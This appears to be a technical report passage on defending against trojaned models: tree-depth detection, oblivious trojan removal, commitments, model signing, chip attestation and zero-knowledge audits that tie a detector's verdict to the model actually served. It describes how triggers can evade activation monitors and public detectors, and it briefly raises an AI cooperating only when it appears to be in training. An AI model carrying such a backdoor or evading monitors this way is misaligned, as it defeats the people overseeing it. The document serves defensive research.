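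Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. If all inputs are equally likely, a given leaf 30 questions deep receives about one input in a billion, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one ordinary input in a million to leaves that deep. A trigger has to reach a deep leaf in either the clean tree or the trojaned one, so the defender can flag inputs that go unusually deep. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences that examine how a network computes its answer. But they also describe a trojaned logical formula in which every component receives only common combinations of inputs, even when the trigger is present, so a monitor that looks for rare activity in single components would miss it.

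They are partly motivated by the possibility that an AI system could learn to cooperate only when it appears to be in training. In that case nobody would have picked the trigger at random, and a defence that relearns the function might relearn the same behaviour. They consider checks on the model's mechanism more promising, especially with access to the full training record.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

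*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove any trojan without first detecting it to washing hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

The idea comes from older work on faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 101 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute 60 + 60 safely, a user can pick a random number, say 17, and have the program compute 60 + 17 = 77, 60 − 17 = 43, and then 77 + 43 = 19 (modulo 101). The program never computes 60 + 60 directly, so an error planted on that input has no effect. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

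Goldwasser and colleagues do the same when the true labels follow a nearly linear function. To label an input x*, they pick two random points on a line through x*, run the model on both and extend the line through the two outputs to x*. If the model outputs 9 at distance 4 from x* and 11 at distance 5, the line gives 1 at x*, even if the attacker has made the model output 100 there. Each point on its own is a typical random input, so the model is probably accurate on it. They repeat this several times and take the median.

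This method needs only black-box access to the model, and it protects against an attacker who chose x* deliberately, which the game of Christiano and colleagues doesn't allow. Smoothing, which averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of x*, can fail because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x* without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy. The attacker can't do the same to most of the inputs that this method might pick.

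The method works only if the suspect model is accurate on average and the true labels are close to a known kind of simple function. The owner can test the first condition on a modest number of labelled examples, but usually has to assume the second. Goldwasser and colleagues have methods for linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. For the last of these, they use the suspect model only to find which patterns in the input matter, then estimate the size of each effect from fresh data. This produces a complete clean model that is almost independent of what the attacker did.

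Even for linear functions, the suspect model must be very accurate. The basic method can multiply the model's errors by 20n, where n is the number of inputs, so with 10,000 inputs the model must usually be accurate to within 0.000005 for the answer to be accurate to within 1. An improved version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true labels is random rather than malicious. Neither face recognition nor language is known to follow a function simple enough for these methods. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

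## How can a detector's verdict be tied to the model that is served?

The detector's verdict and the server's proof have to refer to the same commitment to the model's weights, such as a hash. Suppose an inspector finds no trojan in weights whose hash begins with 4f2a, while a hosted service proves that its answers come from weights whose hash begins with 91c7. Both claims can be true, but the customer has no evidence that the served model is safe, because the inspector examined a different one.

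A proof of inference can't fill this gap by itself. As *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains, the client accepts the proof if some set of secret weights matches the commitment and produces the answer, and trojaned weights can do both.

### A chain for one bank

Suppose a bank pays for a hosted model that approves or rejects loan applications. As in the example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the bank worries about a trojan that responds to the last digits of the amount requested, and the vendor won't release the weights. The bank could ask for the following:

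1. The vendor publishes commitments to the training data and the finished weights. A proof of training can show that the weights came from that data.
2. An inspector scans the weights and confirms that they match the commitment.
3. The inspector signs a verdict that names the commitment, the detector and its settings, the result and the date.
4. The host sends each answer with a proof, or a chip's attestation, that it came from the committed weights. The bank's software checks this and compares the commitment with the one in the verdict before it approves a loan.
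5. Whenever the weights change, the vendor publishes a new commitment and the inspector scans again.

| Step | Whom or what the bank must trust | What a failure would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | the hash function | one model for the inspector and another for the bank |
| Scan | the inspector and the detector | a trojan with a valid certificate |
| Sign | whoever holds the inspector's signing key | a forged verdict on any model |
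| Serve | the cryptography, or the chip and its maker | a trojaned copy behind a clean verdict |
| Update | the bank's own list of accepted commitments | an unscanned new version, or an old one that the inspector has since rejected |

The vendor should commit to a model before learning which detector the inspector will use, or it could retrain the model until the detector passes it. Even then, the chain does not correct the detector's mistakes. Any altered model that the Microsoft detector missed could have received a signed verdict and then served answers with valid proofs.

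The inspector also has to scan the version that the host runs. Many proof systems replace the original model with a whole-number version, whose weights have a different hash. Someone must either scan that version or prove that applying the declared rounding rule to the scanned model produces it. The same applies when the host compresses the model or adds an adapter. Commercial services change their models often, so a bank that scans once a year could rely for much of the year on a verdict about a model that the host has already replaced.

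### Signed files and records of origin

Software companies already sign their programs, and since 2025 they have had a common format for signing models. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition under the standards body OASIS, recommends signing three kinds of claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes how someone made the model and from what, and a property claim covers anything else about it, such as a test score. The result of a trojan scan would be a property claim. Each claim identifies who made it, and the recipient decides whether to trust that person or company.

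A model can consist of many files, including the weights, settings and tokenizer. The signer therefore hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication. Recipients should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it into memory. At the first of CoSAI's three maturity levels, an organisation signs individual models. At the second, it links each model's signature to those of the models it was built on, and at the third it adds structured records that software can compare with a policy. A bank at the third level could automatically refuse any model without a recent scan by an inspector on its list.

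Some sites where people download models have started to support signing. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free signing tool in April 2025 from a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload, using the uploader's account identity. The prototype records each signature in a public log, which makes it harder to misuse someone's identity unnoticed.

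These signatures show who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee robustness. In a 2023 demonstration that Zeng and colleagues cite, researchers edited the language model GPT-J-6B to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. A signature could have shown that the file didn't come from the model's original developer, but if an insider there had made the edit before signing, the signature would have been valid.

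Zeng and colleagues therefore want hubs to scan every model they host and to show its origin and audit status before anyone can download it or use it through an API. They also want hubs to warn users that a model can pass an audit and still be unsafe. The signing schemes above could carry such a notice, but when NVIDIA describes its signatures, it mentions only hashes and optional metadata, such as the version and training settings, and no trojan scan.

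### Measurements signed by a chip

A signed claim about a model or dataset is only as reliable as the person who made it. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a program in a trusted execution environment to make the claim. The program loads the model or dataset and measures it, and the chip signs the result together with hashes of the inputs and the program. Anyone who knows what the program does can then rely on the result without seeing the model.

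Laminator uses separate programs for separate statements, which share hashes. Let h(M) be the hash of the model. The attestations include:

- training: h(M), the hash of the training data and the hash of the architecture;
- accuracy: h(M), the hash of the test data and the score;
- inference: h(M), the hash of the input and the hash of the output.

Because h(M) appears in all three, a client can conclude that an answer came from a model with a known score and known training data. A trojan scan could add another statement containing h(M), the detector's hash and the verdict. Duddu and colleagues say that Laminator can attest any property expressible in Python, which would include many of the detectors described earlier, but they didn't test a detector.

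The client has to trust the chip's maker and whoever certified the measuring programs and the datasets. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key could forge any of these statements. A bug in a measuring program is also a risk, because the chip attests only that the program ran, not that it measured the right thing.

Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on Intel's SGX with six small models of 12,290 to 14.7 million weights. Attestations added at most 0.32% to the time for training, 0.35% for accuracy tests and 2.05% for statistics about a dataset, compared with doing the same work inside SGX without them. The percentages are low partly because SGX is slow. Training a text classifier with fewer than 2 million weights took about 59 hours, and the hashing and signing added 0.12 seconds.

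For single answers the overhead was much larger, from 40% to 3,955%, because a hardware attestation takes 23 to 32 milliseconds and the smallest model takes less than one millisecond to load and answer. The program can instead create a signing key at startup, have the chip attest that key once, and sign each answer with it. This reduced the overhead to between 17% and 117%. Much of the remaining time was spent hashing the model again for every answer. A service that kept the model in protected memory could presumably hash it just once.

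### Auditing weights that only the vendor sees

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, get a similar result from cryptography alone. Their protocol, ZkAudit, has two stages:

1. The vendor commits to the training data, trains the model in an order set by public random numbers, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof of every training step. The proofs end in a commitment to the final weights.
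2. An auditor sends a function F. The vendor computes F(data, weights) and publishes the result with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

The auditor learns the result and the model's architecture, but not the data or the weights. Because the auditor chooses F after the vendor commits, the vendor can't tune that version of the model to pass. The vendor can refuse an F that reveals too much, such as one that outputs the training data.

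The cost depends mainly on F. One audit checked whether a film recommender was ranking an item lower than its own scores implied. Estimating the item's position to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. A check for copyrighted pictures in a set of 1,020 flower photographs cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, compared the recommender with a version trained under changed conditions, which required proving two training runs. Checking a proof of a training step took about 10 milliseconds.

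None of these audits looked for trojans. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit, like other proofs of training, doesn't protect against poisoned data. But F can also run on the data, so an auditor could in principle use it to apply one of the data filters described earlier to examples that nobody outside the company may see.

### Has anyone run a trojan detector inside a proof?

At least one group has tied a detector's verdict to the model it checked, on a very small network. *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Thai, 2022) considers phone users who train copies of a shared model and send in their updates. The server needs to reject trojaned updates without seeing the users' weights, which could expose their private data. Each user therefore runs a trojan check and proves the result in zero knowledge.

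The check looks for an idle unit that a trojan could be using. It runs the model on test data, finds the unit with the lowest average activation, removes it and measures accuracy again. The model passes if accuracy falls by more than a set amount, because this shows that even the least active unit was contributing to accuracy.

For a three-layer digit classifier, a proof took a little over 5 minutes with a soundness error of 0.06 and about 7 minutes with an error of 0.03. Each repetition of the protocol multiplies the error by 2/3, so an error of one in a million would take 35 repetitions, or about 26 minutes at the same speed. Errors of 0.06 and 0.03 provide little protection because a cheater can retry in private, and at 0.03 a cheater would succeed after about 33 attempts on average. The published algorithm makes cheating even easier because it hashes each repetition separately, so a cheater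 can retry them one at a time.

The detector also wouldn't suit a modern language model. Zeng and colleagues planted trojans in units that were already nearly idle in three ordinary open models. Removing one of those units barely changes a clean model's predictions, so clean models would fail the detector's check too.

Better detectors' verdicts are harder to prove, particularly when they find nothing. If trigger inversion finds a working patch, the vendor can prove that by running the model on a few stamped images. To prove that it found no suspicious patch, the vendor has to prove that the whole search was carried out correctly. In ZkAudit, proving one training step on one photograph took at least 47.5 seconds for a standard version of MobileNet, a compact image classifier. A search with 1,000 steps and 32 photographs per step needs 32,000 comparable calculations, which would take about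 18 days to prove for each label. Newer provers are much faster, but language models are much larger than MobileNet.

A verdict from a detector that only reads the weights should take far less work to prove. For the linear classifier tested on the TrojAI models, the proof would need only 1,000 multiplications plus evidence that the selected weights belong to the committed model. But the vendor has to know F to compute it, and once a detector is public, an attacker can train the next model to evade it. Khilar's experiments showed this for another weight-based method.

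### Proving that a trojan has nowhere to hide

*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) addresses one class of trojan without detection. It considers a LoRA adapter for a public language model whose operator uses a monitor that multiplies the activations by a public matrix M and examines the result. The monitor cannot detect any change δ to the activations for which Mδ = 0, so an adapter could use such a change to carry a trigger.

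Scanning the adapter for this doesn't work well, because honest adapters use the invisible directions too. In GPT-2, a monitor on one attention head misses 640 of 768 dimensions, and honest and trojaned adapters overlapped on every statistic of this kind that Dahlem and Vieira tried. They instead have the publisher build the adapter so that it can't read those directions. The adapter's change to the weights is BA, and the publisher proves in zero knowledge that A = CM for some secret matrix C. Then, for every invisible δ,

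BAδ = BCMδ = 0.

For example, if the monitor reads only the first two of three numbers, A must have a zero in its third column, so the third number does not affect the adapter's output.

Proofs for GPT-2-sized adapters were about 6 kilobytes long and took 6.4 to 48 seconds to produce and 96 to 347 milliseconds to check. On a model with 0.5 billion weights, restricted adapters kept 98% to 99% of their usefulness.

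The guarantee doesn't cover trojans in the public base model or trojans that use directions visible to the monitor, which the monitor still has to detect. A check when the server admits the adapter ties the proof to the adapter's exact bytes, but Dahlem and Vieira leave out the case of a compromised server that later loads something else, so the bank would still need a proof or attestation with each answer.

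### A trusted auditor or a cryptographic audit?

The vendor could also let an auditor inspect the weights under a confidentiality agreement. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that this is rarely practical, because the auditor needs scarce expertise and strong security to protect the vendor's trade secrets, and there may be nobody both sides trust. Dahlem and Vieira add that such an agreement only means the bank must trust the auditor instead of the vendor.

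These arguments leave out the advantages of giving an auditor direct access when the concern is trojans. No single known function F reliably finds trojans, but an auditor can try several detectors and design new tests to follow up anything odd, as the AI models that inspected Microsoft's altered files could. The auditor can also keep the methods secret from the vendor, which makes it harder to tune the next model against them. A proof could show that the vendor ran a weak detector perfectly, but that is less useful to the bank than a good inspection by someone it has reason to trust.

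Protected hardware offers a compromise because it lets an auditor's program examine the weights without the auditor taking a copy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes safety benchmarks run this way, so that outsiders can confirm which model the auditor tested and under what conditions. In April 2026, the paper described zero-knowledge proofs as still impractical for models with tens of billions of weights. FlashProve has since produced such proofs for a much larger model, but a thorough scan may need thousands of runs of the model.

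*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where the parties won't trust hardware and want evidence they can verify again later. It recommends sampled proofs for a heavy stream of requests, and protected hardware where the parties trust the chip maker. Sampling suits the bank poorly because one triggered application is enough to obtain a fraudulent loan. If the bank trusts the host not to tamper physically with the chip, it could more reasonably have an auditor inspect each model version directly and require a hardware attestation with every answer.
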